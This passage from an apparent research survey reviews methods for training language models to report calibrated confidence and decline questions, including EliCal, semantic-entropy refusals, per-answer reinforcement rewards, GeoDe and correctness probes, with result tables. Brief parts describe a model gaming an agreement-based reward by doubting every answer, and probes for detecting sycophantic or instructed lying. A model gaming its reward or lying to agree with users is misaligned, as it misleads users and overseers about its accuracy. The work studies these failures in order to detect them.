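Entropy separates the first two rows, but self-consistency doesn't. Neither separates the last two, even though the model is completely wrong in one and completely right in the other. Entropy also isn't a probability, so it works better for choosing which questions to decline than as a confidence target.

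The third signal is a question's distance from a flat boundary in the model's hidden states. *Purging the Gray Zone* (An, Lou and colleagues, 2026) trains a probe that computes w·x + b from a hidden state x. The boundary is where this equals zero, and the distance from it is |w·x + b| / ‖w‖. The sign of w·x + b predicts whether the model knows the answer, and the distance indicates how clear the case is. The probe learns w and b from graded answers, but questions added afterwards need no grading. Training on graded answers also lets the probe catch some errors that the model makes consistently. If the composer question resembles others that the model got wrong, its hidden state may fall on the "unknown" side even when all ten samples are "Graz".

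### Half a million questions, then a thousand labels

Ni and colleagues argue that correctness labels teach a model both to report confidence and to align that confidence with its accuracy. If self-consistency can teach the model to report confidence, aligning it with accuracy may need few labels. Their method, EliCal (elicitation, then calibration), separates the two steps.

In the first stage, the model learns to predict its own self-consistency. LoRA matrices and a small output layer compute a number from the question before the model answers, much like the P(IK) estimate of Kadavath and colleagues. The training loss is the squared difference between this number and the target. In the second stage, the same matrices and output layer are trained further on a small set of graded questions, with measured accuracy as the target. The composer question would have a target of 0.7 in the first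 stage and, if it were among the graded questions, 0.3 in the second. The original weights stay fixed in both stages. Because the number comes from an output layer, these experiments don't test whether a model can learn to state its confidence in words.

To test this at scale, Ni and colleagues assembled HonestyBench from ten public sets of factual questions with free-text answers. Five supply the 567,647 training questions: Natural Questions, TriviaQA, HotpotQA, 2WikiMultihopQA and ParaRel. HotpotQA and 2WikiMultihopQA ask questions that combine several facts, and ParaRel generates its questions from templates. The other five, with 32,805 questions, are used only for testing. For each question, the benchmark includes one greedy answer and 20 sampled answers from each of three models. A 32-billion-parameter Qwen model judges both agreement and correctness. The self-consistency targets don't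 require anyone to write reference answers, but they take about 12 million generated answers per model.

The table gives AUROC in percent for Qwen2.5-7B. The five columns on the right are the held-out sets.

| Training | Held-out average | SQuAD | WebQuestions | ComplexWebQuestions | MuSiQue | PopQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None; 20 samples for each test question | 70.20 | 66.16 | 76.26 | 77.50 | 70.76 | 70.44 |
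| Self-consistency targets only | 69.66 | 60.66 | 76.61 | 74.77 | 66.56 | 74.60 |
| 1,000 correctness labels only | 77.32 | 71.59 | 71.48 | 69.33 | 66.96 | 86.13 |
| Both stages, 1,000 labels | 84.47 | 78.48 | 80.11 | 79.85 | 78.09 | 91.74 |
| All 567,647 correctness labels | 85.75 | 81.19 | 81.30 | 80.45 | 79.58 | 92.11 |

With both stages, training on 1,000 labels comes within 1.3 points of training on all the labels. Self-consistency targets alone do no better than sampling 20 answers at test time, but the trained model needs only one pass over the question. Using both stages also improves calibration on the held-out sets, with an ECE of 0.06, compared with 0.12 for the 1,000 labels alone and 0.24 for self-consistency targets alone.

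The averages count every question equally, so PopQA, with 43 percent of the held-out questions, influences them most. If each set counted equally, the four trained models would score 70.6, 73.1, 81.7 and 82.9. The two-stage method would keep its advantage, but the gap between labels alone and self-consistency alone would shrink from 7.7 points to 2.5. On WebQuestions and ComplexWebQuestions, self-consistency alone scores about five points higher than labels alone.

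Results for a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model followed the same order, with held-out averages of 72.90, 79.62, 84.01 and 85.97. The gain was smaller on Llama 3 8B, where two-stage training reached 79.5 and plain sampling reached 77.5. Two-stage training scored lower than plain sampling on ComplexWebQuestions (75.2 against 79.6) and MuSiQue (70.4 against 76.0), and using all 567,647 labels did not close either gap. A confidence estimate based only on the question can miss information that 20 sampled answers provide.

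### Where agreement misleads

Self-consistency ranks Qwen2.5-7B's answers well on TriviaQA (AUROC 90.20) but barely better than chance on 2WikiMultihopQA (55.40). It also ranks them poorly on ParaRel (62.93) and SQuAD (66.16). Ni and colleagues do not explain the difference, but their calibration results suggest a cause. The ECE of self-consistency is 0.04 on TriviaQA and between 0.25 and 0.31 on 2WikiMultihopQA, ParaRel, SQuAD and PopQA. On PopQA the ECE is 0.29 and the model is right only 21 percent of the time, so underconfidence can account for at most 0.21 of it. The model must often give the same wrong answer repeatedly, as in the "10 Graz" row.

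Several kinds of question could produce this gap between confidence and accuracy. If a question has only two possible answers, samples have little room to differ. If a template asks for the nationality of someone with an Italian-sounding name, the model may make the same plausible guess every time. Ni and colleagues did not test either explanation, and the figures show only that confidence and accuracy diverge on these sets.

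Correctness labels help most in these cases. Adding 1,000 labels to the self-consistency targets raised AUROC from 86.23 to 87.51 on TriviaQA, but from 54.36 to 82.05 on 2WikiMultihopQA and from 62.05 to 84.31 on ParaRel. 2WikiMultihopQA and ParaRel make up just over half of the training questions, so about half of 1,000 randomly drawn labels would come from them. AUROC also rose on datasets that supplied no labels, by 18 points on SQuAD, 17 on PopQA and 3.5 on WebQuestions. The model seems to have learned which kinds of question it tends to get wrong with confidence, and to have recognized similar ones in other datasets.

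Rescaling agreement to match measured accuracy, as Steyvers and colleagues do, lowers calibration error but still gives two questions with the same agreement the same confidence. On 2WikiMultihopQA, a wrong answer with high agreement therefore gets the same confidence as a correct answer with equally high agreement. The second stage of EliCal can separate them because it takes the question as input.

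### Two samples, and a change of format

Training on self-consistency needs few samples per question. The two-stage model scored 84.80 on the held-out average with two samples and 84.47 with 20. By contrast, the score for plain sampling at test time fell from 70.20 with 20 samples to 65.58 with two.

Two samples per question can be enough because training averages over many questions. Suppose each new sample for the composer question has a 0.7 chance of matching "Graz". Two samples give a target of 0 with probability 0.09, 0.5 with probability 0.42, and 1 with probability 0.49, and the mean of these targets is 0.7. Each target is crude, but squared-error training pulls the prediction toward the average over similar questions, and a set of half a million questions contains many of them. Using two samples reduces the number of answers to generate from about 12 million to 1.7 million, including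 the greedy ones.

All ten datasets in HonestyBench ask for free-text answers, and Ni and colleagues note that most of the questions come from Wikipedia. The held-out sets are therefore a mild test, because they change the source of the questions more than the topic or format. Ni and colleagues also ran a harder test on the multiple-choice exam MMLU, which changes both. The two-stage model stayed ahead of the labels-only model on MMLU even when both had all 567,647 labels, but with the same labels the two were almost equal on the held-out free-text sets (85.83 and 85.75). Ni and colleagues conclude that large-scale training on internal signals generalizes better than fitting labels from particular tasks.

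The result suggests this, but it comes from one benchmark, and the paper plots the MMLU scores without stating their values. With full labels, the two-stage model also trains on the same questions twice, once for each target, so some of its lead could come from longer training. A control trained twice on correctness labels would separate the effect of longer training from the effect of using both targets.

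### Refusals placed by semantic entropy

A moderately wrong signal can still give a usable confidence target, because 0.7 expresses some doubt. A refusal training set instead needs a yes-or-no decision on whether to refuse each question. Before EliCal, Tjandra and colleagues used semantic entropy to make that decision. For each question, they drew ten answers from Llama 3 8B Instruct at high randomness and one standard answer at low randomness. If the entropy exceeded a cutoff, the training target was "I don't know the answer." Otherwise, it was the model's standard answer, whether or not that answer was correct.

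They tried nine cutoffs from 0.25 to 2.25. The composer question has an entropy of 0.61, so its training target is a refusal at the two lowest cutoffs and the model's standard answer, probably "Graz", at the other seven. If the model always gives the same wrong answer to a question, the entropy is zero and the target is never a refusal.

The training sets were small, with 2,000 questions each from TriviaQA, Natural Questions, SQuAD without its passages, and BioASQ, a biomedical set. Tjandra and colleagues trained on one set and tested on the others, and also trained on a mixture of three and tested on SQuAD. Their measure is the accuracy-engagement distance,

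AED = √[(I² + (D − C)²) / 2D²]

where D is the number of questions and I and C are the numbers answered incorrectly and correctly. Lower is better. A model that answers everything has an AED equal to its error rate, and a model that declines everything scores 0.71.

For brief answers, the average AED on new datasets (lower is better) was 0.473 for models trained with refusals based on semantic entropy, 0.508 for models trained with refusals based on correctness labels, and 0.525 for the original model. Entropy-based training beat the original model in all 13 tests on new datasets, with larger gains where the original model did worse. On SQuAD, the original model scored 0.702, about the same as declining every question, and the trained models scored 0.61 to 0.63. On TriviaQA, where the original model scored 0.253, the gain was under 0.01. When the prompt asked for full sentences, the original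 model did better in four of the 13 tests, including all three on TriviaQA.

Entropy labels may have outperformed correctness labels partly because of how many refusals they produced, and not only because of which questions they marked for refusal. Tjandra and colleagues chose the entropy cutoff using 500 graded validation questions from each training source, while correctness labels had no adjustable setting. The original model gets about 71 percent of SQuAD questions wrong, so correctness labels turn about that share of a SQuAD training set into refusals. The model trained on them scored 0.326 on TriviaQA (lower is better), much worse than the original, while the entropy-trained model scored 0.252.

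A later replication in *Teaching LLMs to Abstain via Fine-Grained Semantic Confidence Reward* (An and Xu, 2025) supports that caution. When models were trained on ParaRel alone, refusal training based on semantic entropy transferred worse than refusal training based on correctness labels in four of six tests. The entropy-trained Llama 3 8B answered 9 percent of SciQ's science questions correctly, down from 65 percent before training, because it declined so many.

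### Rewarding the confidence of each answer

Semantic entropy gives one value per question. An and Xu instead use reinforcement learning with a reward for each sampled answer. The model writes ten answers to a question and marks each "sure" or "unsure". A second model groups the answers by meaning. An answer earns a confidence reward of 1 if it is marked "sure" and its group has at least five answers, or if it is marked "unsure" and its group is smaller. In testing, An and Xu count "unsure" as an abstention.

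On the composer question, this reward favors "Graz, sure" and "Linz, unsure", although Linz is the correct answer. A second reward, with four times the weight, favors answers that match the reference. Leaving aside a fixed reward for correct formatting, "Graz, sure" then earns 1, "Linz, sure" earns 4 and "Linz, unsure" earns 5. Training therefore favors "Linz", and once five of the ten samples give that answer, the internal signal supports being sure of it and "Linz, sure" earns the full 5.

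Without the accuracy reward, the model flagged almost every answer as unsure, because it could earn the confidence reward by giving varied wrong answers and doubting all of them. An and Xu also remove every question with an entropy below 1 before training, which would exclude the composer question and any question to which the model gives the same wrong answer ten times.

They trained on 15,000 ParaRel questions and compared methods with a reliability score. A question counts as known if the original model answered it correctly, and unknown otherwise. The reliability score is the harmonic mean of two F1 scores, one for answering known questions correctly and one for declining unknown ones. Each F1 score is the harmonic mean of precision and recall. The table gives the reliability score in percent.

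| Model and training | ParaRel (trained on) | TriviaQA | Natural Questions | SciQ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, refusals from correctness labels | 79.0 | 49.5 | 43.5 | 39.5 |
| Llama 3 8B, refusals from semantic entropy | 76.6 | 47.7 | 40.0 | 31.0 |
| Llama 3 8B, reinforcement learning with entropy labels | 73.9 | 65.0 | 49.5 | 57.0 |
| Llama 3 8B, reward for each answer | 74.3 | 70.8 | 61.3 | 62.3 |
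| Qwen2.5 7B, refusals from correctness labels | 82.7 | 54.4 | 38.7 | 48.3 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, refusals from semantic entropy | 76.5 | 45.4 | 47.2 | 54.0 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, reinforcement learning with entropy labels | 79.0 | 72.0 | 55.3 | 61.0 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, reward for each answer | 76.6 | 81.1 | 66.8 | 64.6 |

Training on correctness labels gives the highest score on ParaRel, the training source, but does much worse than rewarding each answer on new datasets, where the per-answer reward scores highest in all six tests. Testing only on held-out ParaRel questions would therefore have led to choosing the wrong method.

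Much of that gain came with the switch from supervised training to reinforcement learning, which raised the score by 7 to 27 points on the new sets with the same entropy labels. The finer signal, a reward for each answer, added another 4 to 12. The reinforcement learning models also write an answer before they judge it, whereas the supervised ones must decide whether to decline before writing anything. An and Xu did not separate the effect of that order from the effect of the training method. Their model also takes three to four times as long to respond as the original.

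The score has no category for questions that the original model got wrong and the trained model gets right. On ParaRel, accuracy for Llama 3 8B rose from 48.8 to 59.4 percent, so at least a tenth of the questions belong in that missing category. This is less of a concern on the new sets, where accuracy fell in all six tests. Those drops also show how much abstention reduced correct answers. On Natural Questions, the share of questions that Llama 3 8B answered correctly and stood by fell from 37.1 to 21.7 percent.

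### Removing examples near the boundary

GeoDe, a method from An, Lou and colleagues, uses an internal signal to decide which training examples to leave out. They graded a model's answers to 10,000 TriviaQA questions and trained a probe on the hidden states. From the remaining TriviaQA questions, they selected the 25 percent farthest from the probe's boundary. Questions on the "known" side kept their reference answers, and those on the "unknown" side got "I don't know". The probe's predictions were unreliable for the quarter of questions nearest the boundary, and its AUROC fell below 0.6 for the nearest tenth.

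GeoDe resembles CRaFT, the filter by Zhu and colleagues, but CRaFT tends to drop firm errors, while GeoDe can turn them into refusals if the probe places them far on the unknown side. If the probe wrongly places a firm error on the known side, the model trains on a reference answer it doesn't know, and the results of Kang and colleagues suggest this will teach it to guess.

The table gives the same reliability score, in percent, for models trained on TriviaQA. SimpleQA is a set of short factual questions chosen for being hard, and the original models answer only 6 to 7 percent of them correctly.

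| Model and training | TriviaQA (trained on) | Natural Questions | SciQ | SimpleQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, prompt allowing refusals | 48.8 | 58.7 | 10.4 | 23.8 |
| Llama 3 8B, refusals from correctness labels | 74.4 | 58.7 | 63.5 | 25.4 |
| Llama 3 8B, GeoDe | 77.1 | 64.0 | 68.3 | 30.7 |
| Qwen3 8B, prompt allowing refusals | 63.2 | 59.8 | 57.6 | 19.5 |
| Qwen3 8B, refusals from correctness labels | 75.0 | 58.7 | 59.3 | 21.0 |
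| Qwen3 8B, GeoDe | 77.6 | 61.6 | 59.8 | 21.7 |

These figures use the hidden state at the end of the question. A version that uses the state after the model's answer did about as well. On the new sets, GeoDe improved on plain correctness labels by about 5 points for Llama 3 8B and by 0.5 to 2.9 points for Qwen3 8B. A 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model also improved on all four sets, while a 1.7-billion-parameter one improved on three and fell from 54.1 to 53.8 on Natural Questions.

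To test whether distance from the boundary matters, An and colleagues trained Qwen3 8B on different quarters of the data. Training on the farthest quarter gave a score of 61.6 on Natural Questions, compared with 58.4 for a middle quarter and 58.0 for the nearest. The gap between the best and worst quarters was under 4 points. A simpler filter, which asks each question ten times and keeps only those with ten right or ten wrong answers, scored 60.0. Plain correctness labels scored 58.7, so this filter recovers a little under half of GeoDe's gain without using the model's internal states, though it needs a reference answer for every question. Training on only the farthest 6 percent of the data lowered the score to 52.6, below the score for the nearest quarter.

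An and colleagues also tested unanswerable questions, including questions about invented entities and the unanswerable part of SelfAware. With GeoDe, Qwen3 8B declined 88 percent of the SelfAware questions, compared with 83 percent with correctness labels. These sets contain only unanswerable questions, so a model that declined everything would score 100 percent. The result therefore doesn't overturn the NAVER team's finding that models trained on correctness labels can express doubt about the wrong questions, which came from a set that mixed answerable and unanswerable questions.

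Comparing the two refusal tables suggests that the source of the training questions can matter more than how refined the labels are. Llama 3 8B, trained to refuse using plain correctness labels, scored 43.5 on Natural Questions and 39.5 on SciQ when the training questions came from ParaRel, but 58.7 and 63.5 when they came from TriviaQA. These differences of 15 and 24 points are several times larger than GeoDe's gains. The size of the effect is uncertain because the two papers graded answers differently and used different training settings, but ParaRel's templates plausibly hurt transfer.

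### What still needs a reference answer

Each of the four methods uses an internal signal to save grading, but none does without reference answers.

| Method | What the internal signal supplies | What reference answers still supply |
|---|---|---|
| EliCal | A confidence target for every training question | Accuracy on 1,000 questions |
| Semantic entropy refusals | Which questions to decline | The cutoff, from 500 validation questions per source |
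| Reward for each answer | When to write "sure" or "unsure" | An accuracy reward on every training question |
| GeoDe | Which examples to keep, and their known or unknown status | 10,000 graded questions for the probe, and the text of the known answers |

The case for replacing labels entirely is strongest when a user needs only a ranking of answers and the model's mistakes are scattered. On TriviaQA, Qwen2.5-7B reached an AUROC of 86.23 when trained only on self-consistency targets, compared with 88.96 when trained with all the labels. On WebQuestions, which it had not trained on, it reached 76.61 and 81.30, respectively.

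Agreement among a model's samples isn't enough to determine how confident the model should be. Agreement of 0.7 can correspond to 50 percent accuracy on one question set and 20 percent on another, and the difference can't be determined from the samples alone. Neither can the right cutoff for abstaining. A modest number of graded questions is enough, because they only have to set a scale or a cutoff.

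Agreement among a model's answers can't distinguish consistent errors from consistent correct answers, so correcting for those errors requires correctness labels. The labels need to cover the kinds of questions where the model makes such errors, and a developer has to grade some answers first to find them. EliCal used 1,000 graded questions for this, but they came from five varied sources, and the held-out sets resembled those sources. It is untested whether the correction would transfer to a field such as law, where a model may be consistently wrong about different things.

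Internal confidence signals save the fewest labels in reinforcement learning. When the reward is based on agreement, the model can raise it by changing how it answers. An and Xu prevented this with a reference answer for every training question, so the internal signal supplemented correctness labels rather than replacing them.

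## What a trained model learns about its own accuracy, and which part carries over

Whether EliCal's correction of confident errors would carry over to an unfamiliar subject depends on what a model learns when trained to predict its own accuracy. It could learn how often it is right on certain kinds of questions, or it could learn to detect how firmly it settles on one answer, right or wrong. *LLMs Learn different forms of metacognition* (Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer, 2026) presents an experiment that distinguishes between these possibilities.

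### Ten models, five data sets

Yax and colleagues used factual multiple-choice questions because the probabilities a model gives to the options show its whole answer distribution without sampling. They took questions from MMLU-Pro, a benchmark of academic exam questions, and MedMCQA, a collection of medical exam questions, and generated a third set of arithmetic problems. MMLU-Pro and the arithmetic problems each have a four-option and a ten-option version, which makes five data sets.

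Yax and colleagues used each topic either for training or for testing. They trained models on 11 MMLU-Pro subjects, including physics and law, and tested them on computer science, history and philosophy. The medical test topics were ophthalmology, physiology and skin. In arithmetic, the test topic was multiplication by a one-digit number, and training covered the other eight combinations of operation and difficulty. For each data set, they searched 10,000 random splits for one where every model was about equally accurate on the training and test topics, so a weaker result on the test topics is unlikely to be due to harder questions.

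The ten open-weight models come from the Qwen, Llama, Mistral and phi families. For each one, Yax and colleagues trained LoRA matrices together with a probe on the last layer. The probe outputs a number between 0 and 1 after the model reads the question and options but before it answers. The training target was the probability the original model gives to the correct option. They repeated every combination of model and data set five times.

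On the held-out topics, the average correlation between confidence and accuracy rose from 0.04 before training to 0.73 after it, and it rose for every model and data set. The 0.04 comes from percentages that the untrained models wrote out and the 0.73 comes from a probe, so the gain combines the effect of training with the effect of measuring confidence differently. Correlation also doesn't measure calibration, since a confidence that always equaled half the true accuracy would correlate with it perfectly.

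### Two signals in one number

To see what the trained confidence follows, Yax and colleagues compared it with a second quantity, which they call output consistency:

consistency = 1 − H / ln M

where H is the entropy of the model's probabilities over the options and M is the number of options. It is 0 when the model spreads its probability evenly and 1 when it puts everything on one option. It plays the same role as the agreement among sampled answers in the previous section, and it has the same blind spot. Suppose the composer question offers four towns, and Linz is correct.

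| Probabilities for the four towns | Accuracy | Output consistency |
|---|---|---|
| Linz 0.97, the others 0.01 each | 0.97 | 0.88 |
| Graz 0.97, the others 0.01 each | 0.01 | 0.88 |
| Graz 0.7, Linz 0.3 | 0.30 | 0.56 |
| 0.25 each | 0.25 | 0 |

If a model's confidence follows its consistency, it is high both on questions the model almost always gets right and on those it almost always gets wrong, so a plot of confidence against accuracy has a U shape. Qwen3.5-9B showed this pattern on medical questions after training on MedMCQA. Its confidence correlated at 0.94 with consistency and at 0.81 with accuracy. Its confidence was far too high on many questions it almost always got wrong, and never fell below 25 percent, the score for guessing, although its accuracy was lower than that on many questions.

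The pattern reversed on arithmetic, where the correlation was 0.99 with accuracy and 0.84 with consistency. Across the ten models, the correlation with accuracy was 0.12 lower than with consistency on MMLU-Pro and MedMCQA, and 0.27 higher on arithmetic.

Yax and colleagues describe consistency tracking as first-person knowledge, because the model uses a property of its own state that exists for any question. They call accuracy tracking third-person knowledge, because the model learns from its record on the training questions, much as an outside observer could. This agrees with Kapoor and colleagues' finding that one model can judge another's answers. *Masked by Consensus* (2026) found that on factual questions, a probe on a model's own hidden states predicted that model's correctness better than a probe on another model's states, but in mathematics neither had a consistent advantage.

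The third-person account doesn't fully explain the arithmetic result. The test set is a single category, so knowing an average for each topic could not produce a correlation of 0.99 within it. The trained network has to tell individual multiplications apart, either from features such as the length of the numbers or by calculating better than the original model did. Accuracy targets could teach it to calculate, because they indicate whether the option the model favored was right. The experiment doesn't show which happened. If the network learned to calculate, its confidence in arithmetic comes more from checking the answer than from knowing its own limits.

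### How far is far from the training data

Yax and colleagues suspected that the distance between training and test topics explained the reversal, because the arithmetic test topic lies between its training topics, while philosophy is unlike anything in the MMLU-Pro training set. They tested every trained model on the held-out topics of all five data sets. Models trained on arithmetic tracked accuracy more closely than consistency on both arithmetic versions, with a correlation 0.23 higher, but tracked consistency more closely on MMLU-Pro and MedMCQA, by 0.14. Models trained on MMLU-Pro or MedMCQA tracked consistency more closely on every data set, including their own, so even a new subject from the same exam was too distant for them to track accuracy.

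For individual questions, they needed a measure of distance. An embedding model, which turns text into a vector so that similar texts lie close together, encoded each question with its options. The distance from a test question to a training set is then

d = (1/100) · Σ (1 − cos(e, e′))

where e is the vector of the test question and the sum runs over the vectors e′ of its 100 nearest training questions. They compared d with

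Δe = |accuracy − confidence| − |consistency − confidence|

which is negative when confidence lies closer to accuracy and positive when it lies closer to consistency. Each of the 38,581 test questions gives one point for each of the five training sets. Δe rose with distance, with a correlation of 0.49, so a straight line in d accounts for about a quarter of the variation.

That predictor is useful because it needs no reference answers for the new questions, but the evidence is narrower than the number of points suggests. Only the models trained on arithmetic followed accuracy on their test topics, so d may mostly separate arithmetic questions from the rest. A second experiment supports this. Yax and colleagues retrained everything with the probe in the middle of the network, to check that consistency wasn't leaking into the probe from the output layer. The models still followed consistency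 on the MMLU-Pro and MedMCQA topics, by 0.13, which rules out the leak. But the correlation with accuracy fell from 0.73 to 0.55, the preference for accuracy in arithmetic almost disappeared, and the correlation between distance and Δe dropped to 0.07. Distance therefore predicted Δe only when there were models that tracked accuracy to begin with.

### Consistency first, accuracy later

The two signals also appear at different times. Across training checkpoints, the correlation with consistency peaked early and then stayed level. On MMLU-Pro and MedMCQA, confidence at first followed consistency on both training and test questions. With further training, it came to match accuracy almost perfectly on the training questions but kept following consistency on the test topics. For this analysis, Yax and colleagues trained on MedMCQA for eight passes over the data instead of one, to study overfitting.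 In arithmetic, confidence switched to following accuracy almost at once on both training and test questions.

The early checkpoints already contain the part of the improvement that transfers to new topics, and the later ones add memory of particular questions and closely related ones. A developer who watches only the training questions would see the model's confidence estimates improve steadily and conclude that it was learning where it makes mistakes, but most of that improvement would not appear on new topics.

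### Confident errors on unfamiliar topics

If this holds in general, correctness labels improve precision near the training data, and a model that is consistently wrong about something far from it will report high confidence in the wrong answer. Yax and colleagues suspect that no training can fully remove such errors. A model learns false claims from its training text as readily as true ones, and both can leave the same internal trace. EliCal's held-out sets may have been near its training data by the measure above, which could explain why it looks like a counterexample, but nobody has computed the distance.

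The prediction is hard to test on ordinary questions, because a model usually judges its own answers correctly. In *Diagnosing Correctness Probes under Self-Judgement Confounding*, Lu (2026) therefore collected right answers that the model rejects and wrong answers that it endorses. Four models of up to 14 billion parameters each wrote eight free-text answers to every question, in mathematics and in a set that asks for the names of film actors. Lu kept the questions with at least one right and one wrong answer, took one of each, and asked the model whether each answer was correct. A probe for correctness should score the rejected right answers higher than the endorsed wrong ones.

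Lu built a simple probe from the difference between the average hidden states of right and wrong answers, then transferred it from mathematics to films and from films to mathematics. In all eight combinations of model and direction, the probe ranked wrong answers the model endorsed above right answers it rejected. When Lu separated a component for self-judgment from one for correctness, the self-judgment component carried over in every case, while the correctness component always scored below chance. Self-judgment, a yes-or-no verdict on a finished answer, is different from output consistency, but here too the model's view of its answer carries over to a new subject.

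Other probe studies reach similar conclusions. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (2025) argues that hidden states show whether the model is drawing on stored knowledge. Probes therefore catch inventions that have no connection to the question but struggle with errors that arise from the same recall process as correct answers. Those errors are more common on popular topics. *Semantic Entropy Probes* (2024) finds that probes trained to predict semantic entropy detect false answers on unseen tasks better than probes trained on correctness.

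### Probes trained on several kinds of truth

Training on more kinds of material is the obvious remedy. Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) tested this remedy in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, using probes on Llama 3.3 70B. Their data covered true and false statements of five types (definitions, facts about the world, logic, fiction and ethics) and two kinds of lying. In one, the model abandons its own answer to agree with a user who claims expertise. In the other, the prompt tells the model to pretend to be dishonest, so a true statement goes against what the user expects.

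A probe trained on any one of the five types worked well on the other four, but these probes scored an AUROC of about 0.55 on the two kinds of lying, barely above chance. A probe trained on everything together did about as well on each domain as the best single probe.

This last result is weaker evidence for variety than it appears, because the mixture included every domain in the test. It shows that one linear boundary can work for all of them, but it doesn't show that a broad mixture helps a probe detect kinds of falsehood it wasn't trained on. Ying and colleagues warn that coverage "is never guaranteed," but they cite earlier work by Liu and colleagues in which probes trained on a single data set lost about 25 percent in accuracy on new data, while training on more than 40 sets gave robust transfer across tasks.

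Ying and colleagues also found a measure that predicts transfer almost perfectly. They take the weight vectors of two probes, w_A and w_B, and compute

similarity = w_Aᵀ Σ w_B / √[(w_Aᵀ Σ w_A)(w_Bᵀ Σ w_B)]

where Σ is the covariance of the hidden states in the test data. The covariance discounts directions in which the states hardly vary. This similarity explained 98 percent of the variation in AUROC between domains, compared with 56 percent for the ordinary cosine. It can't replace the distance measure of Yax and colleagues, however, since w_B comes from a probe trained on labeled data from the new domain. A developer who had those labels could train on them directly.

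Chat training moved the representation of sycophantic lying away from those of the other types. Probes trained on the non-ethical statements scored 0.74 on sycophantic lying in the base version of the 70-billion-parameter model and 0.62 in the chat version. When Ying and colleagues pushed the hidden states of an 8-billion-parameter Llama along the probe directions, most of the domain-specific directions slightly improved the model's preference for correct answers, while the general one slightly reduced it, so a direction that is good for monitoring many domains may be poor for changing behavior.

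The study does not test the prediction about confident errors. Its factual statements are simple and widely known, such as that Paris is the capital of France, so the model's beliefs about them are nearly always true. A probe that tracked only belief would therefore transfer just as well as one that tracked truth.

### From factual recall to logic and mathematics

Kale (2026), in *Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models*, tested confidence predictors across larger gaps between training and test data. A probe first estimates whether a model's answer is correct from its hidden states after it has answered. A second predictor is then trained to reproduce that estimate using only the hidden states from before the answer. Kale compared this distilled predictor with an ordinary probe trained directly on correctness labels, using five open models of 8 to 32 billion parameters and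 nine data sets in three domains: factual recall, logical reasoning and mathematics. The table gives ECE after training on 500 examples, averaged over the models.

| Test questions | Probe trained on correctness labels | Distilled predictor |
|---|---|---|
| Same data set | 0.23 | 0.19 |
| Another data set in the same domain | 0.31 | 0.27 |
| Another domain | 0.60 | 0.56 |

Within a domain, the distilled predictor kept its advantage on a new data set. Across domains, it beat the ordinary probe at three of the seven training sizes and lost at the other four, with no trend. More importantly, both methods had an expected calibration error (ECE) between 0.55 and 0.63 across domains, however many training examples they had. A constant confidence of 50 percent would have done far better, with an ECE of at most 0.15, because Kale balanced the data so that neither right nor wrong answers made up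 more than 65 percent.

An ECE this large suggests that the predictors gave extreme values, possibly because hidden states from a new domain fall outside the range on which the predictors were fitted. Kale reports only ECE for this test, so the predictors may still have ranked answers better than chance despite being badly calibrated. That makes the result hard to compare with the correlations that Yax and colleagues report.

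Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues (2025), in *No Answer Needed*, did measure ranking. They fitted a linear probe to the hidden states at the end of TriviaQA questions and tested it on free-text questions about cities, birth years and Olympic medals. For comparison, they trained classifiers on embeddings of the question text, which contain nothing about the model's internal state. The best text classifier was slightly ahead on TriviaQA, but the probe beat the best alternative by 4 to 22 points of AUROC on the three new factual sets. This roughly matches what the two-signal account predicts, since a text classifier can only learn which questions the model tends to miss. On GSM8K, a set of math word problems, no method did well, and training on more TriviaQA examples didn't help.

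### Free-form answers and larger models

The experiment that separates the two signals most cleanly is also the most restricted. Yax and colleagues report that it used only multiple-choice questions answered without written reasoning, few data sets, one embedding model for measuring distance, and models of 3 to 9 billion parameters with weights compressed to four bits, although one of the models, phi-4, has 14 billion. Multiple-choice questions always show the correct answer and limit wrong answers to a few options. In free text, a model that doesn't know the answer can produce many different wrong ones, and that inconsistency would make its errors easier to spot.

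A model can give the same wrong answer repeatedly, so agreement between its answers doesn't catch every error. In *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models*, Meyer, Rossi and colleagues (2026) put the same 100 TriviaQA questions to two models from different families and drew three extra answers to each. All three extra answers matched the original in four of one model's nine errors and two of the other's eight. The confidence that the models wrote beside their answers, without special training, separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.956 and 0.937, compared with 0.765 and 0.790 for agreement. Stated confidence in these models therefore seems to contain information about correctness that agreement misses, which is hard to reconcile with the 0.04 that Yax and colleagues measured before training. With 17 errors in total, the study is too small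 to show how general this is. Kale found much weaker signals in OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6, whose confidence after answering factual questions scored 0.61 and 0.70.

Lu's free-text experiment doesn't settle the matter either, because it keeps only questions that a model sometimes gets right. This excludes the hardest kind of confident error, in which the model gives the same wrong answer all eight times.

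Size may help. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues found the strongest and most consistent correctness signal in their largest model, a 70-billion-parameter Llama, which was also the only one with a sizable advantage on the Olympic questions. But they didn't measure how consistent the models' answers were, so the stronger signal could be a better indicator of how settled the model is, whether it is right, or both. The model family may matter as much. In *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026), a correctness probe on a small Llama model kept 81 percent of its margin over always guessing the more common label when it moved between three question sets. Probes on small Gemma and Qwen models did worse than that guessing strategy on average. Two of the ten models that Yax and colleagues trained are Llamas, and none is a Gemma.

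## Variety of topics in the training set

The results of Yax and colleagues suggest that a model tracks its own accuracy only near its training data. If so, training on more subjects might help, since fewer new questions would be far from that data. This is hard to test because adding a data set usually adds examples too, and often a new answer format and level of difficulty.

### One task or four

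Kadavath and colleagues (2022) made the most direct comparison. They trained one version of P(IK), their estimate of the probability that a model will answer correctly, on TriviaQA alone, and another on TriviaQA, arithmetic, short Python programs and LAMBADA, in which the model supplies the missing last word of a passage. The table gives the results for their 52-billion-parameter model.

| Test questions | AUROC, trained on trivia only | AUROC, trained on four tasks | Brier score, trained on trivia only | Brier score, trained on four tasks |
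|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.864 | 0.873 | 0.151 | 0.145 |
| Arithmetic | 0.928 | 0.987 | 0.194 | 0.042 |
| LAMBADA | 0.606 | 0.853 | 0.431 | 0.108 |
| Python programs | 0.687 | 0.881 | 0.164 | 0.109 |
| GSM8K (math word problems) | 0.624 | 0.752 | 0.200 | 0.121 |

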